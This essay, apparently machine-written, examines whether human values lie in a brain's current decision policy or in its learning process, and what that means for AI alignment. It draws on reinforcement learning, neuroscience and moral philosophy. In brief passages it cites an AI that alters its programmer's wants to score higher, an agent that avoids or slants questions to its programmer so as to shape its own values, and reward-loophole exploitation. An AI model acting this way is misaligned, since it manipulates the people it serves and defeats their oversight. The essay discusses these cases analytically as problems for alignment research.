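# Whether human values lie in how a brain decides now or in how it learns

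## How a brain's decisions and its learning fit together

Value extraction is the attempt to derive what a person values from a model of their brain or behaviour, so that an artificial intelligence (AI) can serve those values. It is part of AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people want. Its appeal is that people describe their own wants incompletely and sometimes wrongly, while whatever drives their choices must be somewhere in the brain. June Ku has worked out a formal method for deriving values from a brain. Eliezer Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), from 2004, would have AI serve what humanity would want if it knew more and had developed further. But experience, growing up and thinking things over change a person's brain and what they want, so any such method has to specify which feature of the brain, at which time, counts as the person's values.

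Aronowitz's *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities* describes an imagined woman, Masha, who grew up in a religious Jewish household and sincerely meant to live by the religious law. Later she became an atheist and disavowed rules such as the separation of meat and dairy. Her conscious thoughts, feelings and choices are now secular. Yet when she plans lunch she still asks whether to have meat or dairy, and she still divides her days at sunset. If she had asked instead whether she wanted something spicy, she might have eaten a different meal. Aronowitz concludes that Masha values a secular life but also still values parts of her old one, because the old commitments survive in how she sorts her options.

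If an AI can read Masha's brain, which version of her should it serve? The candidates include the girl who kept the law, the woman who rejects it, the old woman she will become, and Masha as she would be if she had thought the matter through. Stating this choice precisely requires a model of how deciding and learning fit together. The usual model comes from reinforcement learning, the study of how an agent improves its choices through experience of reward.

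### Reward signals and learned values

The reward signal is an innately generated signal, from food, pain, company and so on, that drives changes in what a person wants. The value function is the brain's learned estimate of how much future reward a situation or plan promises. Temporal-difference learning is a simple procedure for improving that estimate. It compares what the learner expected with what came next:

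δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

V(s) ← V(s) + αδ

Here s is the current situation, s′ is the next one, V is the value function and r is the reward signal. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The prediction error δ is positive when things turn out better than expected. The learning rate α, also between 0 and 1, is the share of the error the learner corrects at each step.

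de Font-Reaulx (2026), in *Evidentialism about Reward*, uses the example of a mouse that hears a sound and then receives cheese. Let the cheese give a reward of 1, let the learning rate be 0.5, and let the trial end with the cheese, so that V(s′) is 0. The mouse begins with no expectations about the sound.

| Trial | Value of the sound before | Prediction error | Value of the sound after |
|---|---|---|---|
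| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.875 |

Each error is half the one before, and after n trials the value is 1 − 0.5ⁿ, which approaches 1 without reaching it. If the cheese fails to appear on the fourth trial, the error is −0.875 and the value drops to 0.4375. With a learning rate of 1, the value would rise to 1 after one meal and fall back to 0 the first time the cheese was missing. De Font-Reaulx, citing a 1997 paper by Schultz, Dayan and Montague, writes that the activity of dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, encodes δ.

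A decision rule turns the value function's estimates into action. In one rule that Aronowitz describes, the agent usually takes the highest-valued act and otherwise takes a random one. With the learned parameters held fixed, the value function and the decision rule together form a decision policy, which maps a person's situation to what they do. The learning rule changes those parameters. The value function estimates future reward, so despite its name it is not the same thing as a person's values. Philosophers disagree about whether reward is what people ultimately care about.

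### A learner is also a policy

Write θ(t) for all the parameters that experience has set in Masha's brain by time t and that bear on her choices. Her decision policy gives the probability of each action in each situation, given θ(t). Her learning rule, U, carries one set of parameters into the next:

θ(t+1) = U(θ(t), experience)

For the mouse, θ is one number, the value of the sound, and U is the temporal-difference rule. For Masha, θ is an enormous collection, and if Aronowitz is right, it has to include the categories she uses to plan as well as the values she attaches to them.

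Masha's parameters at birth are θ(0). Her first experience changes them to θ(1), her second changes them to θ(2), and so on up to today. Given θ(0) and U, her history determines θ(t), which determines how likely she is to do any particular thing. The decision policy and the learning rule therefore combine into one larger function that maps whole histories to actions and never changes. For the mouse, this function is the fixed instruction "after n meals, respond to the sound as if it were worth 1 − 0.5ⁿ".

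Computer scientists routinely use this larger function. The 2025 survey *Statistical Inference in Reinforcement Learning* treats history-dependent policies as the most general kind of policy. In *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Abel, Precup and colleagues define an agent as a function from histories to probabilities of actions, and see "no real distinction" between an agent and a policy.

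Conversely, any way of deciding can be described as learning. Abel and colleagues define a learning rule as a function that picks, for each history, one member of a set of simpler agents. They prove that, for any agent in any environment, infinitely many such sets exclude the agent itself but contain members that reproduce its behaviour when a learning rule switches among them. For example, a man who carries an umbrella whenever it rained the day before can be described as having a single policy with a one-day memory. He can also be described as having two policies, "always carry" and "never carry", and a learning rule that switches between them according to the previous day's weather. We could not tell the two descriptions apart by observing his behaviour. Abel and colleagues claim only that an agent behaves as if it were searching through such a set.

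So we can say either that Masha's policy changed when she gave up the dietary law or that one lifelong policy met with new experience. The choice is partly ours, but the parts of a brain change at different speeds and by different mechanisms, and a division between deciding and learning that follows those mechanisms is better justified than one drawn for convenience.

The translation also does not solve the practical problem. The larger function covers every history Masha could have, including those in which she stays devout, converts to something else or meets a gifted recruiter for a cult. Asking what she would want still requires choosing which of these histories to use, and the dispute is over what to hold fixed when making that choice.

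One option is to freeze θ at its present value and see how the resulting policy handles new situations. Engineers routinely do this with machines. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, call the practice "train-then-fix" and give AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, as an example. They object that a frozen system falls behind when the world is too complicated to master in training, and that it should keep learning wherever a reward signal remains available. Freezing does no harm in simple cases, such as a checkers program that has already solved the game. The comparison with people is imperfect, because designers give a machine its reward and can judge the frozen policy against it, whereas the standard for judging Masha's policy is what is being investigated.

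Another option is to run U forward on the life she will actually lead and serve the wants she will then have. That life would include the AI, so the forecast of her wants would depend partly on the AI's own actions. Behdin and colleagues point out that a recommendation system that keeps suggesting certain content changes its users' preferences.

The remaining option is to run U on chosen inputs, such as accurate information, good arguments and wide experience, towards the point where further input makes no difference.

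The three procedures give different results even for the mouse. Suppose it has had two meals, so the sound is worth 0.75, and the cheese is about to run out. Freezing gives 0.75. Running forward through the next two trials gives 0.375 and then 0.1875. Running to a limit gives 1 with an endless supply of cheese and 0 with none. If a fair coin decides whether each trial has cheese, there is no limit with a learning rate of 0.5, because the value keeps moving between 0 and 1, averaging 0.5. With a learning rate that shrinks in the right way, such as 1/n, the value would settle at 0.5. The limit therefore depends on the inputs, and whether there is one depends on both the inputs and the learning rule.

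### Plasticity, development and reflection

U covers very different kinds of change. Synaptic plasticity is the strengthening and weakening of synapses, the junctions between neurons, in response to activity. It is the closest thing in the brain to the temporal-difference update, and it can start quickly. *Meta-reinforcement learning via orbitofrontal cortex* (Hattori, Hedrick and colleagues, 2023) reports that in slices of mouse brain, dendritic spines, the tiny protrusions that receive many of a neuron's synapses, swelled within two minutes of stimulation and were still larger about ten minutes later. In living mice learning to press a lever, new spines formed over days.

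Development takes years and follows a timetable set largely by genes and hormones. At puberty a child begins to want things that no earlier reward taught her to want. Ageing alters the machinery again, including the dopamine system that carries the prediction error. Plasticity changes θ through U, while development can change U itself and can also change the reward signal, so the same company or meal produces a different r at ten, sixteen and eighty. Adding age and hormone levels to U's inputs can restore a single unchanging U, but it leaves open whether to take Masha's learning rule from before or after puberty.

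Deliberate reflection can take a few seconds or half a lifetime, and it needs no new reward. De Font-Reaulx gives the case of someone who wants a donut, reads "600 calories" and wants it less. An inference has revised their estimate of the donut's value before they have tasted it. Reflection is awkward to place in the notation because it comes out of a person's decision policy, but its conclusions then go back into U as experience. A Masha who enjoys argument will reflect more than one who finds it tiresome, and may end up with different values. In real life the three also overlap. A woman who loses her faith between fifteen and twenty-five has also grown up, met new people and thought hard in those years, and it may be impossible to say which of these caused the loss.

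### Learning carried out by brain activity

So far, synapses have represented what a person has learned, and the passing activity of neurons has represented her use of it in deciding. Research on artificial networks has undermined this division. Two papers from 2016 describe recurrent neural networks, in which activity at one step feeds into the next, trained on long series of related tasks. In *RL²* (Duan, Schulman and Chen, 2016), a slow algorithm gradually set the network's weights, its equivalent of synapses. Those weights came to encode a second, much faster learning algorithm, and the network's activity stored that algorithm's state. *Learning to reinforcement learn* (2016) also found that a network could keep learning within a task while its weights stayed constant, by a procedure that might differ starkly from the one that had trained it.

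Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2018) treated the prefrontal cortex, which is involved in planning and control, and the deeper brain structures it connects to as a recurrent network. They proposed that dopamine slowly adjusts the network's synapses over many related tasks, and that the network's activity then becomes a reinforcement learning algorithm in its own right. This second algorithm explores, estimates values and revises choices within a task.

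Wang and Kurth-Nelson tested the idea in simulation. The network chose repeatedly between two options, each with its own chance of reward, and the chances changed from one problem to the next. After training, they fixed the network's weights and gave it new problems. It still tried both options and found the better one, about as efficiently as standard learning algorithms. In another simulation, the chances were sometimes stable and sometimes volatile. Human volunteers in an earlier experiment had learned faster in the volatile periods, and the network did the same with its weights fixed. Its effective learning rate was orders of magnitude higher than the rate of 0.00005 used to adjust its weights during training. The learning rate varied in both the network and the volunteers, whereas the mouse's learning rate, α, was constant.

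A second line of notation shows the consequence. Let a(t) be the state of activity in the brain. Then

a(t+1) = F(a(t), input; θ)

and F can itself be a learning rule, one that the synapses in θ have come to encode. Someone who freezes Masha's synapses has not stopped her learning. She could still find out in an afternoon which of two cafés is better and change her preference accordingly. To stop that as well one must freeze the activity, which leaves a time-slice, the state of her brain at one moment or over a very short interval. Too short a slice contains no complete thought, let alone a decision. "The way she decides now" therefore needs a stated length of time and a stated list of what stays fixed.

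This was a hypothesis supported by simulations, and animal experiments have since tested parts of it. Hattori and colleagues trained mice to choose between two spouts whose chances of giving water changed every 60 to 80 trials. Over weeks, the mice became better at following the changes. In five mice, the researchers used light after every choice for 30 sessions to block an enzyme needed to strengthen synapses in the orbitofrontal cortex, part of the prefrontal region. These mice improved more slowly than five controls. Blocking the same enzyme in mice already expert at the task did not detectably affect their trial-by-trial learning. But on trials when the researchers silenced the region's activity, recent rewards largely stopped influencing the expert mice's choices.

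The 2018 proposal predicts this pattern, with slow learning in the synapses and fast learning in the activity. The result is strong evidence for one region in one task, but the fast learning could still depend on some synaptic change. The light blocked one form of plasticity, and Hattori and colleagues could not exclude others, such as brief changes in how much transmitter a neuron releases. Other regions also take part in this kind of learning and have their own plasticity.

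Recordings from rats indicate that the slow process alters how prefrontal activity updates values after a reward. In *Meta-learning is expressed through altered prefrontal cortical dynamics* (Sun, Comrie and colleagues, 2026), four rats foraged among three patches, each of which ran down while a rat stayed in it and recovered once the rat left. On the first day with this rule, a reward lowered the signal in the medial prefrontal cortex that favoured leaving the patch. By the fifth to seventh day, the signal rose even after a reward, as it should in an animal that expects the patch to run out. The study did not examine synapses directly, so it does not show what physical change lay behind the new way of updating.

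*Dopamine-independent effect of rewards on choices through hidden-state inference* (Blanco-Pozo, Akam and Walton, 2024) complicates the account of dopamine's role. In the study, mice learned which first move was likely to lead to the port that was currently paying out. Rewards strongly affected their next choices and also changed dopamine activity much as a prediction error should. Yet when the researchers switched dopamine neurons on or off at the moment of the outcome, later choices stayed the same. The researchers propose that the mice used rewards to infer which port was currently the good one, and changed their choices when this belief changed. Similarly, people can behave differently on a Saturday because they know what day it is, without relearning the value of going to work. In the network model the researchers built to reproduce the results, the cortex learns by predicting what it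 will observe, and dopamine trains a different structure, the basal ganglia. The model still allows fast adaptation through neural activity, but dopamine no longer trains the cortex to do it. For value extraction, this means that a sudden change in someone's choices may come from a change in what they believe rather than in what they want.

Evidence about people is less direct. Russin, Pavlick and Frank (2024), in *Curriculum effects and compositionality emerge with in-context learning in neural networks*, built a single network that could learn both in its activity and in its weights, and gave it tasks adapted from experiments on human volunteers. When a simple rule sorted the items, the network learned it from a few examples through activity alone, and did better with related examples grouped together. When there was no simple rule, it made more errors, its weights changed more, and it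 did better with the examples shuffled. People show both patterns. This match in behaviour does not establish that human brains produce it by the same means, but the model suggests that the two kinds of learning interfere with each other. When the network handles a task well through activity, it makes few errors, so its weights change little. If brains are similar, a scan that mapped only a person's synapses would miss some of what she has just learned to want.

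### Four answers

People defend four views about where Masha's values lie. The first is that they lie in her current decision policy, with θ fixed. The second is that they lie in the learning process, U, and that her present wants are only its latest product. The third is that learning discovers values rather than creating them. On this view, θ holds her current estimate of a latent value, which her brain never observes directly but gathers evidence about from reward signals. The fourth is that her values lie where her reflection would end. An AI could reach that point only by extrapolation, which means working out what she would value after more information, thought or experience.

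## The view that values lie in how a person decides now

If Masha's values lie in her current decision policy, an AI that serves her should infer her values from how she decides today, hold θ fixed, and ignore how experience might later change her. Four premises support the view that values lie in the current policy. When a person judges something good, she applies the standard she has now. Her reasons for acting depend on the states she is in when she acts. A brain that could not learn would still value things. The way a person decides can resist the learning that produced it.

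### A standard that a pill cannot change

Yudkowsky argued for a fixed standard in *The Meaning of Right* (2008). If someone slipped him a pill that made him want to kill people, he might go out and kill, but he says that killing would still not be right. By "right" he means a particular test of whether anyone died, whether people are happy, whether they control their own lives, and a great deal more that he could not write down. The pill changes whether his brain applies this test, but murder still fails it.

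Suppose V(x, θ) is how a person with parameters θ rates an outcome x, and the pill changes θ₀ to θ₁. Yudkowsky holds that "right" depends on the outcome alone. It is the function f(x) = V(x, θ₀), with the original parameters built in, so f(murder) is still negative after the pill. If "right" also depended on the person's current brain, the pill would make murder right, because V(murder, θ₁) is positive.

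In *Morality as Fixed Computation* (2008), Yudkowsky applied the same thought to an AI instructed to do what its programmer wants. The AI scores each future by how much it contains of what the programmer would want in that future, weighted by how strongly he would want it. Suppose he weakly wants X, which is scarce, and 20 units of X would score 20. If the AI altered him so that he strongly wanted Y, which is plentiful, 30 units of Y would score 60, so the AI alters him. Yudkowsky points out that people do not rate their own futures this way, or they would welcome the alteration. He compares a calculator that works out 2 + 3 with one that works out what it will display when someone presses those keys, so that any display is correct. Someone who equates the good with whatever her later brain favours is like the second calculator.

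This argument defeats the simplest view on which a person's later wants settle the matter, but anyone can use it at any time. As a girl, Masha could have reasoned that eating meat with milk would still be wrong even if she grew into a woman who did it. To her, becoming an atheist would have been like taking the pill. The adult Masha can reason the same way about returning to religious law. Each is right about what she means by her own words, but that doesn't help an AI choose between them.

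Yudkowsky's fixed standard is also wider than the pill story suggests. It includes the moral arguments that would sway him if he heard them, and he regards his present values as an approximation of the ones he would hold after hearing them all. He even allows arguments to change what he counts as a moral argument, provided everything develops from one starting point. But he rejects the philosopher Toby Ord's summary, on which "I should do X" means that I would attempt X if I were fully informed. Yudkowsky thinks "should" refers to the questions about lives and happiness themselves, not to anyone's decision, however well informed. He therefore firmly opposes the pill but only partly supports the view that values lie in the present policy.

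### Reasons that depend on the present

Derek Parfit compared two theories of rational action. On the simplest version of the present-aim theory, a person has most reason to do whatever will best fulfil the desires she has now. On its main rival, the self-interest theory, she should fulfil her desires over her whole life. Parfit objected that the self-interest theory lets her ignore other people's desires on the ground that they are not hers, but does not let her ignore her own future desires on the ground that she does not have them now. If it can matter whose desire something is, he argued, it can also matter when she has it. Anyone who denies that the time matters will have trouble explaining why the person matters, and may end up with equal concern for everybody.

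He describes a man who works for fifty years to save Venice and pays regularly into a fund for it, but then stops caring because his taste in architecture changes. The question is whether the man must keep paying. He had wanted Venice saved whether or not he went on wanting it, whereas a wish to swim tonight lapses if one no longer feels like swimming. But the money could now buy things he does want. If we think he may stop paying, we accept that a desire can stop giving him a reason to act simply because it is past.

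The theory need not be short-sighted, because a person can care today about her old age. *Parfit's P* reports that Parfit described a class of such theories and preferred a "critical" version, which counts the present desires a person would have if she knew the facts and were thinking clearly, provided those desires are not irrational. An AI that followed this version could not simply copy Masha's policy, because it would first have to correct her factual mistakes.

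Parfit also objected that theories that ground all reasons in desires cannot explain why a reason one will have later should carry weight today. Shemmer, in *Subjectivism about Future Reasons or The Guise of Caring*, thinks Parfit was only partly right about our intuitions, but agrees that future reasons sometimes carry weight in present deliberation. A teenager who cares nothing about his hearing at fifty still seems to have a reason to wear earplugs tonight.

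Brian Hedden defends a more radical view in *Time-Slice Rationality*. He holds that the attitudes a person ought to have at a time do not depend directly on her attitudes at other times, and that her beliefs about her own past and future attitudes should play the same role in her thinking as her beliefs about other people's attitudes. He imagines a woman who enters a teletransporter in New York, which scans and destroys her body and builds exact duplicates in Los Angeles and San Francisco. Philosophers disagree about whether either duplicate is the same woman. Hedden points out that we need not settle this to know what the one in Los Angeles ought to believe, because her present evidence is enough. The past matters only insofar as it has affected her present state of mind. He adds that being rational means thinking and acting sensibly from one's own perspective, and that this perspective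 consists of present mental states.

That paper covers only beliefs. Hedden extended the idea to preferences in a 2015 book, which Lenman (2017) examines in *Reasons without Humans*. One test case is a Russian nobleman who gives to liberal causes when young and to conservative causes when old. His gifts cancel out, so he might as well have kept the money. Hedden holds that the rational "ought" applies to single actions and not to sequences of them, so he considers the nobleman unfortunate, much like someone with a bad memory, rather than irrational.

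Lenman's account shows why Hedden's view is hard to use in support of reading values from the present brain. Hedden applies the standards of rationality to a person's present time slice, but he also believes that exactly one set of ultimate preferences is rational, so what the person wants now may fail those standards. Lenman concludes that Hedden cannot credibly accept the satisfaction of present preferences as the goal, since Parfit attacked that theory with an imaginary man who does not mind what happens to him on future Tuesdays.

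A further difficulty is that serving each rational slice of a person may not serve the person. A review of *Reasons without Persons* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews discusses a student who wants a degree, but who wants to be a doctor one day, a journalist the next and then a biologist. Each day's ambition fits her wish to graduate, so no slice of her is irrational, yet she never graduates. The reviewer suggests that she may lack decisiveness rather than rationality. That may be right, but an AI that served each day's slice would keep changing her course, and she would still not get her degree.

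Podgorski rejects Hedden's starting point in *A Reply to the Synchronist*, arguing that rational norms can govern processes that take time, such as reasoning, and that Hedden's arguments do not count against such norms. DiGiovanni, in *Against dynamic consistency*, sides with Hedden and holds that a person at different times is no more a single decision-maker than different people are. If that is right, an AI that works for Masha for forty years is serving something like many different people. Each has her own reasons on her own day, and nothing in the theory gives today's Masha priority over the others.

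### Values without learning

In January 2025 a participant in an online discussion put a simpler argument to John Wentworth, an alignment researcher. Imagine a human brain with no plasticity, like a language model whose weights engineers have frozen. Its owner would still tend to bring her surroundings into certain states, with the children fed, say, and the house warm. We can call those states her values. Restore the plasticity, and learning will change which states she brings about. On this "change-over-time" model a person has definite values at each moment and learning replaces them with others. (Wentworth himself thinks that what usually changes is her estimate of her values.)

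The argument separates having values from acquiring them. Learning explains how Masha came to want a secular life, but that want can guide her decisions without further learning. Anyone who says values lie in the learning process has to explain why the frozen woman has no values, even though she feeds her children and grieves when they are ill.

"The states she brings about" is too broad a definition, though. A smoker who is trying to give up reliably fills ashtrays, but he doesn't value full ashtrays. Freezing the woman's synapses is also not enough to stop her learning in the thought experiment, because learning can continue in neural activity alone. If we froze that activity too, she could not act.

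The present policy can also influence what learning does next. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, describes an artificial agent that is supposed to learn its values from its programmer. If it can predict the answer to "Should I do action A?", it may avoid asking, or may phrase the question to get a different answer. Its current values then partly determine its later ones. Similarly, a man who has never taken heroin may refuse it because he knows that a few doses would teach him to want it. It is far more natural to say that he is protecting his values than that he is obstructing them, as he would be if his values were whatever his learning rule would lead him to want.

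The heroin case is persuasive because most of us agree with the man. Armstrong describes his agent's behaviour as manipulation of its environment, and a bigot who reads only what flatters his prejudices behaves similarly. So being able to defend an aim is no evidence that the aim deserves defending. But it does show that present aims are more than a by-product of learning, because they help determine what a person will learn. An account of values based only on the learning rule would leave out this influence.

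### What in the present brain carries the values

Even if Masha's values are in her brain today, the AI may not find them stored as a number for each thing she cares about. Hayden and Niv, in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex* (2021), doubt that the brain normally uses such numbers, which they call economic values. An economic value is a single quantity for an item's worth, on a scale common to food, water, leisure and everything else. It is not the value function's forecast of future reward.

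A very thirsty person offered an orange or a car may take the orange, and a person who has to get somewhere takes the car. Neither needs to work out what each option is worth. Many neurons become more active when an animal considers a better option, but Hayden and Niv point out that this activity might reflect attention, a planned movement or the vigour of a response. They propose that brains often learn policies directly, so that experience changes what an animal tends to do in a situation without the animal first assigning a value to each option. They also draw on work by Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic, who argued that people construct their preferences when asked about them, which would explain why different ways of asking get different answers. Hayden and Niv offer their proposal as a hypothesis and accept that the brain can calculate values when it needs to.

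If they are right, the view can still be correct, because a decision policy can exist without stored numbers. But the policy becomes harder to serve. Hayden and Niv describe rules of thumb in which a person compares options on one feature and turns to the next only if the first does not settle the choice. For example, a man looking for a flat might take the cheaper of two if the rents differ by more than £100, and otherwise take the larger.

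| Flat | Monthly rent | Size |
|---|---|---|
| A | £900 | 40 m² |
| B | £980 | 50 m² |
| C | £1,060 | 60 m² |

He chooses B over A and C over B, because the rents are close and he goes by size. But he chooses A over C, because those rents differ by £160. An AI with a perfect copy of his policy could predict his choice between any two flats and still not know which of the three he wants. It would in effect choose for him by choosing the order in which he saw them. If it showed him A and B and then offered him C instead of the one he picked, he would end up with C. If it began with B and C and then offered A, he would end up with A.

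Aronowitz finds values in Masha's habit of sorting lunches into meat and dairy. People sort their options because they cannot compare every possible course of action. Even if Masha's brain kept a list of numbers, such as a rating out of ten for each of four lunches, the list would not include the values found in her sorting.

| | Meat | Dairy |
|---|---|---|
| Spicy | 9 | 5 |
| Mild | 1 | 7 |

Suppose she first picks the category with the higher average rating and then the best dish in it. If she asks "meat or dairy?", dairy has the higher average, 6 to 5, and she eats the mild dairy dish, which she rates at 7. If she asks "spicy or mild?", spicy has the higher average, 7 to 4, and she eats the spicy meat dish, which she rates at 9. Her ratings of the dishes are the same in both cases. An ideal reasoner would compare all four dishes and choose the spicy meat dish either way, but Aronowitz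 limits her argument to agents who, like us, lack the computing power for that.

So an AI that extracted only the ratings would bring Masha the spicy meat, while an AI that copied her whole policy would keep bringing her the dairy. But Aronowitz also attributes the way people divide up possibilities to errors, bias, and their surroundings, such as the layout of buildings. Some of Masha's categories may express an old commitment, while others are accidents. Her policy uses them all the same way, so an AI that looks only at the policy cannot tell which are which.

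### Choosing the instant

At noon Masha is hungry and would give up a lot for a sandwich, but by two o'clock she would not. If her values lie in how she decides at a single moment, we need to specify which moment the AI should use.

We can handle hunger well by treating it as part of the situation s rather than part of θ. Masha then has one policy all day, which is to eat when hungry and work when fed, and the AI can read it at either hour. The same approach works for tiredness, a headache or a bad temper after a missed train.

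Treating a state as a situation to which the policy responds works less well the longer the state lasts. When a man in a three-month depression finds nothing worth doing, it is unclear whether his policy is responding to the depression or has been changed by it. The same is true of grief, a love affair, adolescence or the last years of dementia, and no obvious break separates these from hunger. His friends may be right that the depression is not really him, but they are relying on their memory of him before it. A single slice contains no record of what is usual for him except his own memory, which depression distorts. Averaging over many slices would help, but we would have to choose a period. A week is long enough to even out hunger. Ten years would even out the depression, but in Masha's case it might blend a devout woman with an atheist and describe neither.

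The date of a decision matters even more when the choice changes the chooser. *Choosing for Changing Selves I* discusses the decision to become a parent. A woman may expect that having a child would change what she values, so she could decide by the values she has when she chooses or by those she would have as a parent. The view discussed here favours the values she has when she chooses. But if she delays the decision for a year, the values she has then will count instead, so an AI that can influence when she decides can influence which values count.

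Philosophers have argued over the same problem in the care of people with dementia. Some hold that as long as a person can still value things, carers should not appeal to what he valued before. Others hold that past attitudes can never affect what is good for him now. Franklin-Hall defends a "Revision Model", on which we should ordinarily treat a person's current values as authoritative. This seems a sensible default, and most of the time it gives the same guidance as a strict time-slice view. But to recognise an exception, a carer has to compare the patient's present wants with his earlier life, which requires looking beyond the present slice.

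### Situations the person has never met

The mouse from the previous section has a value for its sound but none for a bell it has never heard. If we kept its brain from changing and rang the bell, the mouse would do something, but its response would depend on how its brain happens to group noises. That is a weak reason to say that the mouse values bells.

People generalise much better than that. Still, someone asked whether she would like to live for three hundred years will probably construct an answer on the spot, and might have constructed a different one if the question had mentioned her grandchildren. The policy does yield an output, so the view still gives an answer, but it is hard to believe that the AI has found a value that existed before the question.

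Asking what she would do in a situation she has never met is also ambiguous, because she would learn while she was in it. Most people dislike their first taste of coffee, and a drinker who could not learn would dislike every later cup too. If we let her learn by drinking it for a month and then ask, we have used her learning rule. A defender can reply that the question is how she judges the prospect today, before she has tasted any. That is consistent, but it means trusting the opinion she holds when she knows nothing about coffee. The same applies to parenthood, emigration and retirement, where people most need to know how they would feel once they had got used to the change.

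### People who want their present values corrected

The strict view is least suited to people who think some of their values are wrong. Yudkowsky's standard example of moral progress is slavery. People once thought it right to enslave defeated enemies, and we think they were mistaken. An AI that served their policies as they stood would have helped them do it. The same conflict can occur within one person. Yudkowsky imagines someone who objects to interracial marriage because it disgusts him, and answers that such a marriage hurts nobody if both partners consent. A man who feels the disgust but accepts this answer will want to be rid of the disgust, so his present policy contains both the disgust and the wish to lose it.

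Defenders reply that a time-slice holds much more than what the person feels at that instant. A sleeping mother still loves her child, because she is disposed to act and feel in certain ways when awake. The slice also includes higher-order preferences, which are preferences about what to want or how to decide. If Masha wishes she could plan lunch without dividing the menu into meat and dairy, that wish is in her brain today. An AI could read it and help her drop the habit without consulting a future Masha. The AI can also use such preferences to tell unwanted habits from real commitments, which it could not do from the policy alone.

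This reply makes learning relevant again for some wishes but not for others. Masha's wish about lunch specifies its own goal, as does a smoker's wish to stop craving cigarettes. But suppose Masha wants to hold whatever view about eating animals she would reach after studying the best arguments. This wish is also in her brain today, but nobody can act on it without working out how the studying would change her. If θ₀ stands for her present parameters and E for the course of experience she now agrees to learn from, the AI has to serve V(x, U(θ₀, E)). Her present state selects E, and her learning rule U determines how E would change her parameters. Yudkowsky's own standard has this form, with the good argument included in E and the pill excluded, because an argument that would sway him would do so by changing his parameters.

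The part of the view that survives is the present self's authority over which kinds of learning count. This is valuable because it explains how a pill and an argument could lead a man to the same new opinion when only the argument should count. But Masha learned her higher-order preferences too, and they change. As a devout girl she might have admitted only the arguments of rabbis to E, whereas as an adult she would add historians and perhaps leave out the rabbis. The two courses of study could leave her with different values, so we again have to choose an instant, this time for her higher-order preferences. Also, few people have preferences detailed enough to settle what belongs in E. Hardly anyone has decided whether to count an argument that persuaded her only because she was tired, or one from a machine much better at arguing than she is.

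## The view that values lie in the process of learning

Masha learned her higher-order preferences the same way she learned the rest of her policy. If experience produced all of it, including the standards by which she judges it, an AI might do better to study how experience produced it. On this view, the AI should examine her learning rule, U, and the reward signals that drive it, and treat her present wants as the latest result of that learning. Some neuroscientists already prefer to describe brains by how they learn, for reasons unrelated to values.

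### The shortest description of a brain

A programmer needs fewer than 100 lines of code to define a network that learns to recognise objects. The trained network has millions of weights. Anyone can inspect them, but Lillicrap and Kording (2019) pointed out in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* that nobody could tell from the weights how the network distinguishes a cat from a dog. They conjecture that brains are similar, so the rules by which a brain develops and learns may be far easier to understand than the resulting connections.

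Lillicrap and Kording reason that some knowledge is hard to compress into a short set of rules. Three rules are enough to make a player unbeatable at tic-tac-toe, which has 255,168 possible games, but nobody knows a comparably short set for Go. Everyday knowledge is also hard to compress. Adults know that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that children and clowns often hold them, and that they are red in a famous song. These facts do not follow from anything simpler, and nobody is born knowing them. Most of the information in a working model of a brain therefore comes from the world, and Lillicrap and Kording advise neuroscientists to concentrate on the rest. In the same year, Blake Richards and colleagues argued for describing brains by their objectives, learning rules and architecture, which is the layout of connections within which learning happens.

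This view is appealing for value extraction because an AI would have relatively little to read and could use what it read in new circumstances. Trained weights are of little use beyond the task a network already performs, whereas someone who knows how the network learned can change it or build another. Similarly, an AI that knew how Masha learns could work out what she would come to want if she emigrated.

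But the description is short because it leaves out whatever came from the world. *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of the Visual System* (2020), a review, notes that a compact description of an artificial vision system can include its architecture, objective and learning algorithm, but not its training data. It raises the question of whether an account of vision must always include every picture in the training set. Like the facts about balloons, Masha's dietary law came from outside her, from her parents and teachers, and nobody could recover it from her learning rule. Nor could they recover her attachment to her brother or to the street where she grew up. A neuroscientist explaining brains in general can omit such things because they differ from person to person, but an AI that serves Masha has to include them, because they are most of what she would want it to protect. Learning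 rules are worth studying because they are compact, but that is no reason to think they contain a person's values.

### Consulting the innate reactions again

A better argument concerns situations a person has never faced. Steven Byrnes (2025), in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, divides the brain's learning between two algorithms, one that builds a model of the world and one that changes desires. When a woman learns that the capital of Uganda is Kampala, her model of the world changes but her desires stay the same. When she tries a new activity and enjoys it, the second algorithm makes her want to do it again. The first algorithm still affects what she does, because her decisions depend on what she expects to happen.

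In the notation of the first section, θ then has two parts, a world-model w and a set of desires d, with a rule for each:

w(t+1) = U₁(w(t), observations)

d(t+1) = U₂(d(t), w(t), reward signals)

Byrnes writes about how to design future AI that would learn as brains do. The second algorithm keeps pushing such an AI's desires towards whatever its reward function scores highly, including loopholes its designers never noticed. One remedy would be to find a concept such as "human flourishing" in the AI's world-model, mark it as very desirable, and switch U₂ off or restrict it.

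Byrnes expects this remedy to fail in unfamiliar cases. A concept like flourishing is a loose set of associations that usually go together, but in a new case some can apply without the others. He mentions the deconversion of an unhappy religious fundamentalist, which may fit some of what we mean by helping a person and conflict with the rest. Someone who faces such a case thinks about it from several angles, notices her innate social reactions to each, and gradually forms an opinion. An AI with only the frozen concept lacks these reactions. Depending on its code, it might form a preference almost at random, dislike every option, or be indifferent.

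Byrnes thinks we overlook this problem because "flourishing" is largely a synonym for "good". We decide whether a strange future counts as flourishing by asking whether it seems good, so the concept appears to extend well. The same is true of "helpfulness" and "human values". If he is right, an AI with a snapshot of Masha's concepts would have her words but not her way of extending them to new cases.

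A commenter on Byrnes's post objected that language models already reason in detail about odd moral cases. Byrnes thinks those cases are less odd than they look, because the internet is full of science fiction and people's reactions to it. A truly unfamiliar case would be like the modern world to an ancient Egyptian. The commenter doubted that people handle such cases well either, since an ancient Egyptian would think we are very bad at worshipping Ra. Byrnes replied that he might have been thinking about this part of the argument wrongly. His argument is about how people reach verdicts in unfamiliar cases, and it doesn't settle whether those verdicts are good.

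It also counts against a narrower target than defenders of the present policy have in mind. Masha's innate reactions are in her brain today, along with her concepts. An AI could copy the whole brain, let the copy think about the new case for an afternoon, and use its answer. But the copy would be learning as it thought, so a defender who accepts this has included part of the learning process in the target.

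### Why people welcome changes in what they want

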